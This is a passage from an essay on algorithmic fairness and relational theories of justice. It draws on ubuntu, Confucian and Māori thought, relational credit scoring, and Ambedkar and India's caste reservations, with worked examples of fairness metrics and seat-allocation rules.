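It is less clear what to do about the imbalance of power. The couple will depend on the same officer next month, and may accept a bag of grain and a handshake because they are afraid to ask for more. Feminist critics have raised a similar concern about violence between partners. Leslie and colleagues explain that in these cases the word "restorative" can suggest that the victim should want the relationship back. Zehr and Gohar urge great caution in such cases, and say that many in the field want the courts to remain as a backup and to protect basic rights. For the ration family, that means having an adviser who doesn't work for the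 government and keeping the right to appeal even after they reach an agreement in the meeting. These measures would help but would not make the two sides equal.

### When the earlier state was unjust

Even if all of this works, it only returns the family to where it was before the program ran. The family may already have been living on too little grain, under a list that never included its youngest child, in a district where officials had always treated Group 2 as likely cheats. Corrective justice has the same limit, as in the example of Alice's stolen computer.

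Transformative justice is an attempt to answer this objection. Its supporters, among them the Canadian Quaker Ruth Morris and the American organiser Mariame Kaba, argue that people should respond to a harm by changing the conditions that made it likely, such as racism or poverty. (Strang and colleagues mention trainers who also use the term for ordinary conferences about conflicts at work or school.) In the ration case, supporters would ask why proof of identity falls on the poorest households, why the state spends money on finding fraud and so little on finding people it has missed, and who gets to write the rules. Some would see India's reservations, its legal quotas for disadvantaged groups, as a response to past wrongs on a similar scale.

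Xiao and colleagues connect their fourth goal, reform, with this tradition, but few of the changes they counted would satisfy Morris or Kaba, because most stayed within one organisation. LinkedIn, for example, revised a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias, which is worthwhile but does not change the labour market.

Transformative justice has its own difficulties. It doesn't specify who has the authority to remake a welfare system, or how a meeting about one family's grain could do so. Kaba's version grew out of the movement to abolish prisons and mostly tries to avoid the state, which is awkward when people want the state to deliver food reliably. Large reforms also take years, and officials can use them as a reason to put off small payments. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues insist that changing a system cannot replace direct redress to the people it has already harmed. Even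 if the ration law were made fair, the couple would still be owed 100 kilograms of grain.

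## Ubuntu, Confucian and Māori accounts of justice

Desmond Tutu linked restorative justice to ubuntu, but he mostly used the word to praise people who are generous, friendly and compassionate. A bank could not use that description to decide which loan applicants to refuse. Philosophers have tried to work out what ubuntu requires in particular cases. Confucian and Māori writers also start from relationships, though they disagree about which relationships come first and who has authority over them.

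### Ubuntu as a moral theory

Ubuntu comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa and roughly means humanness. People often explain it with the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, wanted a principle exact enough to set beside Kant's or the utilitarians'. In his chapter of Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), which revises an article from 2007, he starts with twelve moral judgements and looks for the theory that best explains them all. Six are about as common in the West as in Africa, such as the judgement that it is wrong to discriminate by race when allocating opportunities. Metz thinks the other six are more widespread south of the Sahara. According to these, it is wrong, at least to some degree:

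- to make policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus;
- to make retribution the central aim of criminal justice instead of reconciliation;
- to create wealth mainly by competing instead of cooperating;
- to distribute wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need;
- to ignore other people and break communal norms;
- to fail to marry and have children.

He illustrates the judgement about need with a saying about cows. If your first cow gives you enough milk, then under ubuntu you should give away the milk of the second.

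Metz then tests six theories against the list. Respect for human life does not explain why it is wrong to break a promise when nobody's life is at stake. A duty to promote welfare could permit secret discrimination if the discrimination made people happier overall. Probably the most common reading of ubuntu is that people should realise their own humanity through others, but Metz thinks this gives the wrong reason for helping. In his view, I should help you mainly because it is good for you, not because it makes me a better person.

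Metz's preferred theory is about harmony, which he defines as shared identity combined with good-will, or solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and work together towards common ends. They have good-will when they care how others fare and act for their sake. Either can exist without the other. Staff and managers at a phone company may say "we" without much affection, while two strangers could secretly send each other meals without ever forming a "we". The party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity, so identity can't be enough. On Metz's principle, an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity grounded on good-will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and encourages division and ill-will.

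It matters whether people must promote such relationships or honour them. A lender who publicly shamed one defaulter might bring the rest of the village closer, so a duty simply to promote harmony could justify the shaming. Metz wants to rule this out by forbidding division and ill-will even as a means to harmony.

On this account, a wrong is damage to a relationship. The fraud program wronged the families it struck off the ration list by taking their grain and also by making their neighbours think they were cheats. A designer who followed Metz would ask whether a system sets people against each other, whether it directs help to those who need it, and whether the people under it agreed to its rules.

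Metz claims only that his theory explains the twelve judgements better than the other African candidates do, not that it is true or better than its Western rivals. His argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of judgements, and a reader who sees no duty to have children has less reason to accept a theory designed to explain such a duty.

African philosophers also disagree about why community matters. Metz (2013), in *Two Conceptions of African Ethics*, distinguishes those who value it for its own sake from those who value it because it makes people better off, and finds both ideas in the work of the Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo. Suppose a program replaces a village committee that shared out grain. Everyone eats slightly better, but the neighbours no longer meet. If community matters only because it makes people better off, the change is an improvement, but Metz would count the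 end of the meetings as a loss in itself.

### Menkiti and the pressure to conform

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the community a larger role. *Communitarianism in African Thought* explains that he took the community, rather than rationality, will or memory, to define a person. On his view, a human being becomes a person gradually, through social and ritual incorporation, and can presumably fail to become one. Metz agrees that personhood in this sense comes in degrees, since it is a kind of excellence. But Metz's principle also gives outsiders grounds to criticise a community, such as one united by hatred of a minority. Menkiti's view offers less basis for such criticism, and a careless official might even take it as support for a reputation score.

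Critics have long complained that ubuntu presses individuals to conform. They can draw on Metz's own list, because a gay man who does not want a wife, or a woman who leaves a violent husband, may upset communal norms. Metz replies that these norms carry only some weight and that ubuntu leaves room for individuality. Anthony Oyowe notes that promoting friendly relationships could sometimes justify sacrificing a person's freedom, which is why Metz adds a constraint. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye instead builds individual rights into the theory from the start. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) praises African feminists who rework ubuntu to account for men's power over women.

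Metz's constraint forbids others from harming the woman for the sake of harmony, but it doesn't remove the expectation that she should have stayed. The rights Gyekye defends seem to protect her better. A designer could reasonably accept Metz's principle about relationships and still insist that nobody loses a loan or a pension for living unusually.

### Mhlambi, Birhane and those most affected

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi brought ubuntu into the debate about automated decision systems with *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that the harms of these systems are fundamentally violations of relational personhood. According to Wright (2020), the paper criticises the belief that rationality is what makes someone a person. Someone who holds that belief may see nothing odd in judging a stranger purely by reasoning from her data. For Mhlambi, such a judgement leaves out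 the relationships that make her who she is.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) quotes him telling the interviewer David Weinberger that a process seeking fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow", and that this is fine. Slowness seems fine when deciding whether to launch a system, but when a program is already cutting off people's food, waiting for consensus before stopping it leaves them hungry.

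Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, reaches a similar position by drawing on several sources, including Black feminist thought and research on how bodies and surroundings shape the mind. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) argues that people are too changeable and ambiguous for machines to predict precisely, and that a system which sorts them anyway can help make its predictions come true. People at the margins of society are harmed most when these systems fail, while the large companies and elite universities that build them benefit most.

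She therefore wants designers to begin with the people a system affects most, which involves more than adding them to a survey. A lender that begins with its own losses will see a prediction problem and look for a more accurate model. If it began with the market women it refuses, it might learn that repayments fall due before the harvest, when nobody has cash. It could then change the due date, a solution it would not have found by improving the model.

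Birhane also objects to the idea of "fixing" bias. *Five views on the foundations of data science* explains her point that a fix assumes one correct answer from which the biased system departs. For the lender, the correct answer is whether each woman would repay under the present terms, but those terms may themselves be unfair. Birhane doesn't object to counting, however. Her audit of Tiny Images, an enormous image collection, included a tally of offensive labels and led to the collection's withdrawal. A fairness metric could likewise help show who is most affected, which isn't always obvious because lenders harm some people by refusing them and others by lending them money they can't repay.

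*Understanding AI and power* groups Mhlambi and Birhane together as relational thinkers. They have a lot in common, but they might disagree about the lender's rules. Seeking consensus would give the bank's manager a say and perhaps a veto, whereas starting from those most affected would give the market women priority even if the manager never agreed.

### Confucian duties, harmony and need

Confucian ethics starts from particular roles more than from community in general. The fourth-century BCE Confucian philosopher Mencius lists five relationships: parent and child, ruler and subject, husband and wife, older and younger, and friends. Each relationship has its own duties, which bind both sides. For example, a subject owes the ruler loyalty, and a ruler who lets his people starve has failed in his role.

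*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes Chinese communitarianism as putting social harmony and collective duty above individual autonomy. That is broadly right, but harmony in the early texts does not mean agreement. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a good man seeks harmony without sameness. The *Zuo zhuan*, an early chronicle, compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances vinegar, salt and plums. It compares a minister who always agrees with his ruler to a cook who flavours water with more water.

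In Confucian ethics, people do wrong when they fail in the duties of their role, and those with power can do the most damage. Mencius warned a king that people without a steady living will turn to crime, and that a ruler who then punishes them has set a trap for them. He would have objected to a government that underfunds its food programme and buys software to catch people who lie to qualify for it.

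Mencius also said that a good king attends first to widows, widowers, orphans and old people without children, because they have nobody else to turn to. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, builds a theory of social justice on passages like these. He argues that every household should have enough for a materially secure and ethical life, and that people who are badly off and have no family to support them should get help first. Beyond that, he thinks positions and pay should follow merit and contribution, even if the result is unequal.

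Chan's theory differs from Rawls's once everyone has enough. Rawls would reject the richest of the three economies in the earlier example because its poorest class averages only 20,000. If 20,000 is enough to live decently, Chan's principles give no clear reason to object to that economy.

Other Confucians doubt that the tradition contains a theory of social justice in this modern sense. Ruiping Fan, in *Reconstructionist Confucianism* (2010), puts virtue ahead of justice and rights, and defends treating people unequally according to their family roles. Mencius's audience is another problem, since he was mostly advising kings on how to be benevolent and never gives a hungry widow a way to demand her grain. Chan's principles are coherent as a modern theory in a Confucian spirit, but more doubtful as an account of what Mencius meant. The difference matters for welfare software because a widow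 who is due the grain should have recourse if it is refused, while one who receives it as a kindness can only ask again.

Either way, a Confucian would want a named official to be responsible for her, since a program can't fulfil the duties of a magistrate. A Confucian would object less to choosing staff by measured ability. On this point, Chan's merit principle is close to the equal opportunity metric.

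One objection to role ethics is that it can excuse hierarchy. For centuries, rulers and husbands cited Confucian texts to demand obedience, and the imperial examinations, supposedly a contest of merit, excluded women. Defenders can point to Xunzi, a later Confucian, who taught that people should follow what is right over the orders of a ruler or a father, and to Mencius, who justified killing a tyrant. These passages allow subordinates to argue and sometimes rebel, but they don't give a wife equal standing with her husband, and a lender could still cite the tradition when it asks for a husband's signature on his wife's loan. Many modern Confucians reject that part of the tradition, but they need a reason from outside the five relationships to do so.

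### Māori authority over data

In Māori custom, a wrong involves kin groups from the beginning. In *Tikanga Māori* (2003), Hirini Moko Mead describes a sequence that starts with *take*, a breach. The breach calls for *utu*, a response that restores the balance, and the matter ends in *ea*, when the parties accept that it is settled. Outsiders often translate *utu* as revenge, though it also covers returning a gift. Under a related custom, *muru*, the injured person's relatives could take goods from the offender's family as compensation.

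Māori claims about data also have a legal history. In 1840 many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The Māori text guaranteed them *tino rangatiratanga*, or full authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, applies this idea to information about Māori people, language, culture and environments. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) assert a right to control such data and make those who use it accountable to communities as well as individuals. The network wants to balance individual rights, including privacy, against group rights, and holds that group rights will prevail in some contexts.

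A group may need a say of its own even when every member whose data is used has consented. Suppose 300 members of one *hapū*, a kin group within a tribe, agree to let a lender study their accounts. The lender finds that they default slightly more often than other customers and raises its rates for everyone with a *hapū* surname. The increase also affects members who never took part, including children who will borrow in ten years, and none of the 300 could have consented on their behalf.

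Fairness metrics treat the *hapū* as a variable in a dataset, but under Māori data governance it has representatives who can refuse the study, set conditions or demand a share of the benefit. They could object even to a perfectly accurate model if it would stigmatise their people.

Karen Hao reports in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked people to read sentences aloud in Māori and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used them to build speech-recognition software and refused to sell the data to an American company. This shows that a group can control data it gathered itself. Control over a bank's data would be harder to arrange, because the bank already has the records, its customers belong to many tribes, and some Māori in the cities have little contact with theirs. Someone also has to decide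 who speaks for the *hapū*, and a member who badly wants a loan may disagree with that decision.

### A loan that depends on your friends

Millions of people want to borrow but have no credit history, so lenders look for other evidence. CIPIT (2024), a technology law centre in Nairobi, names Tala and Fuliza as Kenyan platforms that score borrowers automatically. Tala's founder, Shivani Siroya, said in a 2016 talk that people who communicated with more than 58 contacts tended to be better borrowers. Lenddo, which began lending in the Philippines in 2011, looked at who an applicant's contacts were. CNN reported in 2013 that having a Facebook friend who was late repaying Lenddo counted against an applicant, especially if the two often interacted. Google has barred personal-loan apps in its Android store from reading contacts since 2023, but lenders can get similar information in other ways.

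In a simplified version, 100 people from each of two neighbourhoods apply, and 60 in each would repay. The lender refuses anyone with a late-paying friend. A factory has closed in the second neighbourhood, so more people there have such a friend. The lender approves 54 of the 60 who would repay in the first neighbourhood (90%) and 36 of the 60 in the second (60%), which fails equal opportunity. Its engineers then adjust how late a friend's payment must be to lead to a refusal in each neighbourhood, until the lender approves 45 of the 60 in both (75%). The system now meets equal opportunity, but it still refuses 30 people who would have repaid, as many as before, because their friends paid late.

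One applicant is a seamstress whose brother lost his factory job and fell behind on a loan. She can improve her score fastest by no longer talking to him. Metz would object that the lender is rewarding division just when the brother most needs goodwill. A Confucian would object too, because she owes her brother more than she owes a lender. In the *Analects*, a duke boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other. Te Mana Raraunga's principles raise a different problem if the neighbourhood is Māori, because the lender is using information about the brother, who never applied, and about a community that never agreed to its use.

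The accounts differ more when the lender changes the rule. The table shows how each would probably apply.

| Rule | Equal opportunity | Metz's ubuntu | Chan's Confucianism | Māori data governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise late-paying friends, with equal approval of repayers | Passes | Fails, because it rewards dropping a friend in trouble | Fails, especially where the friend is family | Fails without the group's agreement |
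| Reward having many contacts | Passes if repayers' approval rates match | Doubtful, because phone calls are not good-will | Fails people with nobody to turn to | Fails without the group's agreement |
| Let friends volunteer to guarantee the loan | Passes if repayers' approval rates match | Passes if the friends are really free to refuse | Passes if people without friends have another source of help | Depends on who controls the records |

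Rewarding borrowers for having many contacts seems compatible with ubuntu, but it is probably the worst rule for Mencius's widows and orphans, who are likely to have the fewest. It also puts pressure on people to conform, because a quiet person pays more for credit. The voluntary guarantee does best, but a guarantor who stands to lose money may try to shame the borrower into paying, as some Kenyan lenders have done by telephoning borrowers' contacts.

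The metric also detects a disparity that Chan's principles might miss. Before the engineers intervened, the lender refused 40% of the repayers in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other. Metz could condemn this if it divided the neighbourhoods or amounted to racial discrimination, and Māori representatives could object on behalf of their members. But if every household already has enough to live on, Chan's three principles don't require lenders to approve shop loans at equal rates.

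### Attempts to design with ubuntu

Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, thinks ubuntu is too vague to guide the design of algorithms. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) notes that writers variously treat it as a worldview, a philosophy and an ethic, and argues that a developer who reads "a person is a person through others" will not know what to build. He also doubts that ubuntu represents the whole continent. Of the five national AI strategies he examined, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's contains anything like it, and only indirectly, in a list of values such as peace and solidarity.

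Those were the only African strategies available in English, so the sample leaves out much of the continent, including South Africa. A government's failure to mention an idea is also weak evidence that nobody can apply it. Yilma's point about developers is stronger. Metz's principle gives a clear reason to reject the penalty for having friends who pay late, but it can't determine an interest rate or a cut-off score. Equal opportunity can't either, because a lender satisfies it by approving the same share of repayers in each group, whether that share is 75%, 90% or zero.

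Amugongo and colleagues offer the most detailed recent guidance for developers. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means explaining openly what a system is for and why its makers built it that way. They apply these principles to each stage of a project, so that communities help choose the goal and the data, agree on what counts as success, and take part in oversight after launch.

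Their first example is software that advises on antibiotics. Doctors, pharmacists and patients might define success as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays. A public dashboard would show how often the software fails. If a bad recommendation hurt a patient, the team would have to admit it, investigate and repair the damage. In the second example, an AI tutor may help teachers but must not replace them, because learning is partly a relationship.

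Nobody has tested this model. Amugongo and colleagues call it theoretical and say they have no metrics for trust. Much of what they propose, such as consulting users and auditing the system, would also be good practice in places with no ubuntu tradition. The proposals for collective consent and for keeping the teacher owe more to ubuntu. *Beyond a buzzword* warns that writers on AI often invoke ubuntu without letting it change their reasoning. A useful check is to ask which requirements would disappear if the word were deleted.

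*Beyond the Algorithm* offers a requirement that might survive this check, which is that a clinical program's recommendations should also support the relationships that make care possible. A program can recommend the best treatment on the evidence and still ignore a patient's family obligations or her ability to keep to the treatment. The paper argues for what to measure, but someone would still have to measure it. *I Participate, Therefore We Benefit* uses ubuntu to rethink how technology researchers compensate poor communities in Africa for taking part in studies. It draws on researchers' experience, but it is about how research is conducted, and its framework is a proposal.

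*UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a test that developers can run to find out whether safety tools work in ten African languages. It contains conversations in those languages between users and AI agents, based on questions from experts, with labels showing whether each agent's reply complies with a given safety policy. But the test measures compliance with a written policy, so a model could get a perfect score for following a policy that Metz would reject.

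A lender could test the relational claim more directly by scoring applicants on their friends' debts in some randomly chosen towns and ignoring those debts in the others. It could then compare repayment and ask borrowers a year later whether they still speak to relatives who owe money. None of these projects has tried anything similar.

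## Caste, Ambedkar and India's reserved seats

Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar (1891–1956) wanted to abolish the caste relationships he grew up with, whereas Ubuntu, Confucian and Māori writers mostly want decisions to respect relationships that people already value. He came from the Mahars, a caste in western India whose touch most other Hindus thought polluting, and at school he could drink only when someone of higher caste poured the water for him. He later earned doctorates in New York and London and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution.

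### Graded inequality

In 1936 a Hindu reform group in Lahore asked Ambedkar to give its annual address, then withdrew the invitation after reading the speech. He published the text himself as *Annihilation of Caste*. Defenders of caste often described it as a division of labour, which every modern economy has. Ambedkar answered that caste also divides the labourers. It assigns people to occupations by birth, ranks the occupations, and stops people from marrying or even eating with anyone outside their own group.

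Ambedkar described caste as a system of graded inequality. In a society of masters and slaves, all the slaves have the same reason to rebel, but caste has many levels, which he described as "an ascending scale of reverence and a descending scale of contempt". People in the middle suffer contempt from above but receive deference from below, so they would lose something if the system collapsed. He thought this was why the castes that suffered under the system had never formed a common front.

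Graded inequality can mislead an auditor who compares only two groups. Suppose 100 upper-caste, 100 middle-caste and 100 Dalit applicants ask for loans. (Dalits belong to the communities ranked lowest in the caste system and once called untouchable.) The lender approves 60, 45 and 30 of them, respectively. An auditor combines the middle-caste and Dalit applicants and finds an approval rate of 37.5%, against 60% for the upper castes. The lender responds by raising middle-caste approvals to 90. The combined rate is now 60%, which satisfies demographic parity, but the lender still approves only 30 Dalits.

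### Liberty, equality and fraternity

Ambedkar wanted a society based on liberty, equality and fraternity, and he insisted that none of them would last without the other two. In November 1949, near the end of the debates on the constitution, he argued that liberty would let a few people dominate the rest if there were no equality, and that equality without liberty would kill individual initiative. Without fraternity, it would take a constable to enforce liberty and equality. He warned that India was about to enter "a life of contradictions", in which everyone had one vote but social and economic life remained unequal.

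Ambedkar used "fraternity" to mean a sense among Indians of being one people. It partly resembles Metz's harmony, which combines shared identity and good will, and it is just as hard to measure. For example, a government office could hire Dalits at the same rate as everyone else and still employ clerks who refuse to eat with them.

But Ambedkar did not expect existing communities to provide fraternity. When some of Gandhi's admirers wanted to build the constitution on village councils, Ambedkar told them the village was "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance, narrow-mindedness and communalism". In the villages he described, untouchables lived in a separate quarter and depended on higher castes for work, and the whole village might boycott them if they claimed their rights. The constitution took the individual rather than the village as its basic unit.

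Ambedkar was equally critical of religious tradition, arguing that Hindus observed caste because they believed their scriptures required it. He thought reformers were wasting their time organising shared meals, and that people had to marry across caste lines and stop treating those scriptures as sacred. In 1927 he and his supporters burned a copy of the *Manusmriti*, an ancient legal text that ranks people by birth. Gandhi replied to *Annihilation of Caste* that caste had nothing to do with true Hinduism. Ambedkar eventually gave up on reforming the religion, and in 1956, a few weeks before he died, he became a Buddhist along with several hundred thousand followers.

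Ambedkar's ideas are hard to classify as either Western or Indian. He studied under the American philosopher John Dewey, whose account of democracy he borrowed, but he said he took liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not the French Revolution. A designer who wants to follow "Indian values" would have to choose between Ambedkar and many of the traditions he attacked.

### Niti and nyaya

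In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes two Sanskrit words that can both mean justice. *Niti* refers to correct rules, proper conduct and well-designed institutions, while *nyaya* refers to the justice of the lives people actually lead. Classical Indian writers feared *matsyanyaya*, the "justice of the fish", in which big fish eat small ones as they please. Sen argues that a society where the powerful can treat the weak this way is unjust, however well designed its institutions are.

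India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950 and made practising it a crime. This is excellent as *niti*, the justice of rules and institutions, but *nyaya*, the justice people experience in their lives, also depends on whether a Dalit woman can draw water from the village well without being beaten.

Sen uses the distinction to criticise Rawls, who asked what institutions a perfectly just society would have. Sen thinks the answer would not help much in choosing between imperfect options. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help anyone decide whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí, and people can compare two smaller mountains without having heard of Everest. Sen also doubts that Rawls's representatives would all choose the same principles. He imagines three children arguing over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other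 toys, and the third made it. Aristotle would have given it to the player, but Sen thinks all three have serious claims and that impartial people could disagree. Finally, he thinks Rawls relied too heavily on people behaving as just institutions require, and the persistence of untouchability after 1950 supports Sen's criticism.

Rawls's defenders reasonably reply to the first point that his difference principle can rank imperfect options, as it did with the three economies described earlier, and that a comparison needs some standard. Sanskrit specialists have pointed out that *niti* often meant statecraft and that Nyaya is also the name of a school of logic, but Sen's argument does not depend on the vocabulary. Even if an admissions program applies every quota correctly, it is still worth finding out whether the students it admits can afford to stay and whether their classmates drive them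 away.

### How India reserves places

India's quotas, called reservations, cover public jobs, places in education and seats in elected bodies. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2026) gives the current national shares for government jobs and university places. States set the percentages for their own jobs and colleges.

| Category | Share | Who can use it |
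|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes (SC) | 15% | Dalit communities on an official list |
| Scheduled Tribes (ST) | 7.5% | Listed tribal communities, including most Adivasis, the Indigenous tribal peoples of South Asia |
| Other Backward Classes (OBC) | 27% | Other communities that the government considers socially and educationally backward, except their better-off families |
| Economically Weaker Sections (EWS) | 10% | People outside the first three categories with incomes below 800,000 rupees a year |
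| Open | 40.5% | Anyone |

The shares reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are close to their shares of the population, which were 16.6% and 8.6% in the 2011 census. The share reserved for OBCs is well below their estimated share of the population. In 1980 a government commission estimated that OBCs made up 52% of Indians, but it recommended reserving 27% for them to keep all reservations together below half.

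These are vertical reservations. Horizontal reservations cut across them and protect other groups. For example, 4% of government jobs are reserved for people with disabilities, and several states reserve around a third of jobs for women. A Dalit woman belongs to one vertical category and can also benefit from a horizontal reservation.

The Supreme Court has shaped much of the system. In 1951 it struck down a scheme in Madras that shared out college places by community, and Parliament amended the constitution within months to allow special provisions for backward classes. In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the court upheld the 27% quota for OBCs but excluded their better-off members, known as the creamy layer. It also held that reservations should not normally exceed half of all places. Ambedkar had similarly argued in 1948 that reserving 70% of posts would defeat equality of opportunity.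 In 2022 the court upheld the EWS quota by three votes to two, although it raised total reservations to 59.5%. The two dissenting judges objected that the quota excluded poor members of the other three categories.

*Indra Sawhney* also settled how the two kinds of reservation work. A vertical reservation is "over and above" the places that members of the group win on their marks. If a Dalit applicant scores high enough for an open place, she takes that place and leaves the reserved one for someone else. A horizontal reservation is only a minimum, so every woman admitted counts towards the women's quota, however high her marks.

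### Eight seats and 20 applicants

A small college ranks 20 applicants for eight seats. Five of the applicants are Dalits with Scheduled Caste certificates, ranked 3, 12, 15, 18 and 20. The law reserves two seats for Scheduled Castes, and there are no other reserved categories.

If the two reserved seats are over and above, the college first fills the six open seats with ranks 1 to 6, including the Dalit applicant at rank 3. It then gives the reserved seats to the highest-ranked remaining Dalit applicants, at ranks 12 and 15. If the two seats are only a guaranteed minimum, the college starts with ranks 1 to 8, finds only one Dalit applicant among them, and replaces the applicant at rank 8 with the Dalit applicant at rank 12.

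| Rule | Ranks admitted | Dalits admitted | Share of Dalit applicants admitted | Share of others admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 1–8 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| Two seats as a minimum | 1–7, 12 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Two seats over and above | 1–6, 12, 15 | 3 | 60% | 33% |

Demographic parity would also give Dalits two seats, because they are a quarter of the applicants and two is a quarter of the seats. An auditor who applied parity would therefore approve the minimum guarantee, but the auditing software would report that the rule Indian law requires discriminates against applicants who are not Dalits. The American four-fifths rule would give the same results, because under the legally required rule the selection rate for other applicants is 33%, only about 56% of the Dalit rate of 60%.

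The result of applying equal opportunity depends on who counts as "qualified". If only the top eight do, the metric allows only the result with no reservation. If all 20 passed the entrance exam and a pass is enough, equal opportunity leads to the same result as demographic parity. The ranks alone are not enough to decide which definition is right. Aygün and Turhan note that richer applicants spend more on private coaching, and Indians disagree about how far marks reflect merit or luck.

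The difference between the two legal rules grows as Dalits do better, because an over-and-above reservation keeps adding places after the group reaches the target set by a minimum guarantee. Suppose the applicant at rank 12 had come sixth. She and the applicant at rank 3 would now both win open seats, and the applicants at ranks 15 and 18 would take the reserved ones, so four Dalits would get in. Under a minimum guarantee there would still be two, and the reservation would have no effect because both would have got in without it.

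A programmer could turn one rule into the other by accident, by filling the reserved seats first. The applicants ranked 3 and 12 would then take those seats, and those ranked 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would get the open ones. The college would still have reserved two seats, and each list would still be in order of rank, but it would have admitted one fewer Dalit.

On Sen's view, what happened to the students afterwards also matters. Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2010) studied engineering colleges in one Indian state and found that lower-caste students admitted through quotas later earned considerably more as a result. These students came from poorer families than the upper-caste applicants they displaced. But the displaced applicants would probably have gained even more from attending, so the policy helped poorer people financially but probably reduced total earnings.

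### The rule that penalised Dalit women

Combining vertical and horizontal reservations was harder. The Supreme Court laid down a procedure in *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P.* (1995), and public bodies used it for 25 years. In *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*, Sönmez and Yenmez (2022) showed that the procedure had a serious flaw. They explain the flaw with a small example in an earlier version of the paper, *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021).

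There are two open posts, one of which must go to a woman if possible. A third post is reserved for a caste category, here the Scheduled Castes. "General" applicants are those with no vertical reservation.

| Applicants, from highest marks to lowest | 1995 procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|
| General man A | Open post | Open post |
| General man B | No post | No post |
| Dalit man | Reserved post | Reserved post |
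| Dalit woman | No post | Open post for a woman |
| General woman | Open post for a woman | No post |

Under the 1995 procedure, a Dalit woman could not use the women's guarantee in the open posts unless her marks put her among the top candidates for those posts. The general-category woman therefore got the job with lower marks. The Dalit woman could have won it by not mentioning her caste, because claiming the protection for her caste made her lose the one for women.

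Even hiding her caste might not have worked, because officials can often infer caste from a surname. Sönmez and Yenmez describe a case in Bombay in which two applicants had not declared their caste. The employer asked for their school-leaving certificates, found it there and denied them the open posts, and the court dismissed their complaint. In another case, an applicant claimed her reservation when her category had three posts. The authorities then withdrew all three, and she could no longer use the women's guarantee either.

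The repair is simple. The employer fills the open posts first, including the women's guarantee, and considers everybody for them. It then fills the reserved posts from whoever remains in each category. Sönmez and Yenmez proved that, if nobody qualifies for more than one horizontal reservation, this is the only procedure that meets four conditions:

- it meets as many of the horizontal guarantees as it can;
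- nobody loses a post to an eligible applicant with lower marks unless a horizontal guarantee requires it;
- no post stays empty while someone eligible wants it;
- nobody uses up a vertically reserved post if she is entitled to an open one.

By June 2021 they had found 2,067 cases about horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and state high courts, though not all involved the flaw. Judges had contradicted each other for years. In 2013 the Rajasthan High Court made the state give up a better procedure because it differed from the Supreme Court's. In 2016 the Bombay High Court sided with Asha Gholap, a Scheduled Caste woman who had better marks than two women appointed to open-category pharmacist posts.

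In *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), the Supreme Court abandoned the old procedure and endorsed the corrected one, which the Gujarat High Court had set out a few months earlier. Sönmez and Yenmez had circulated the same solution in March 2019. They show that the judges reached it by similar reasoning, but not that the judges got it from them.

Running the selection twice, once with the woman's caste declared and once without it, would test for this flaw. If she does better when her caste is hidden, the selection is flawed. Comparing the selection rates of Dalits and others would be a poor way to find the problem.

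The law leaves open whether a woman with a disability who gets a post counts towards both guarantees or only one. Sönmez and Yenmez prefer to count her once, which leaves the other guarantee for someone else. Aygün and Turhan study counting her towards both, as the state of Odisha requires. This generally admits fewer people through horizontal reservations and more people with high marks. A programmer has to pick one of these rules, and may not realise that this is a political decision.

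### Who counts as a group

Ambedkar's point about graded inequality also applies among Dalits. In Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, many Madigas have long complained that Malas, another Scheduled Caste, take more than their share of reserved places. In the eight-seat example, suppose the students ranked 12 and 15 belong to a large, better-educated Dalit caste and the student ranked 18 belongs to a smaller one. If the state splits the two reserved seats between these castes, the students ranked 12 and 18 get in and the one ranked 15 does not. The college still admits three Dalits, so an audit that compares Dalits with everyone else would give the same figures.

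In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected such subdivisions, holding that the Scheduled Castes form a single class. Six of seven judges overruled that decision in *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024) and allowed states to subdivide the category if they had evidence that some castes were worse off. Telangana has since sorted its 59 Scheduled Castes into three groups and split their 15% quota into shares of 1%, 9% and 5%. Opponents argue that subdivision sets Dalits against one another and that places for the poorest castes may stay empty if few of their members finish school. The first objection is serious for anybody who cares about fraternity, but a shared category that mostly benefits its strongest members won't do much to build it either.

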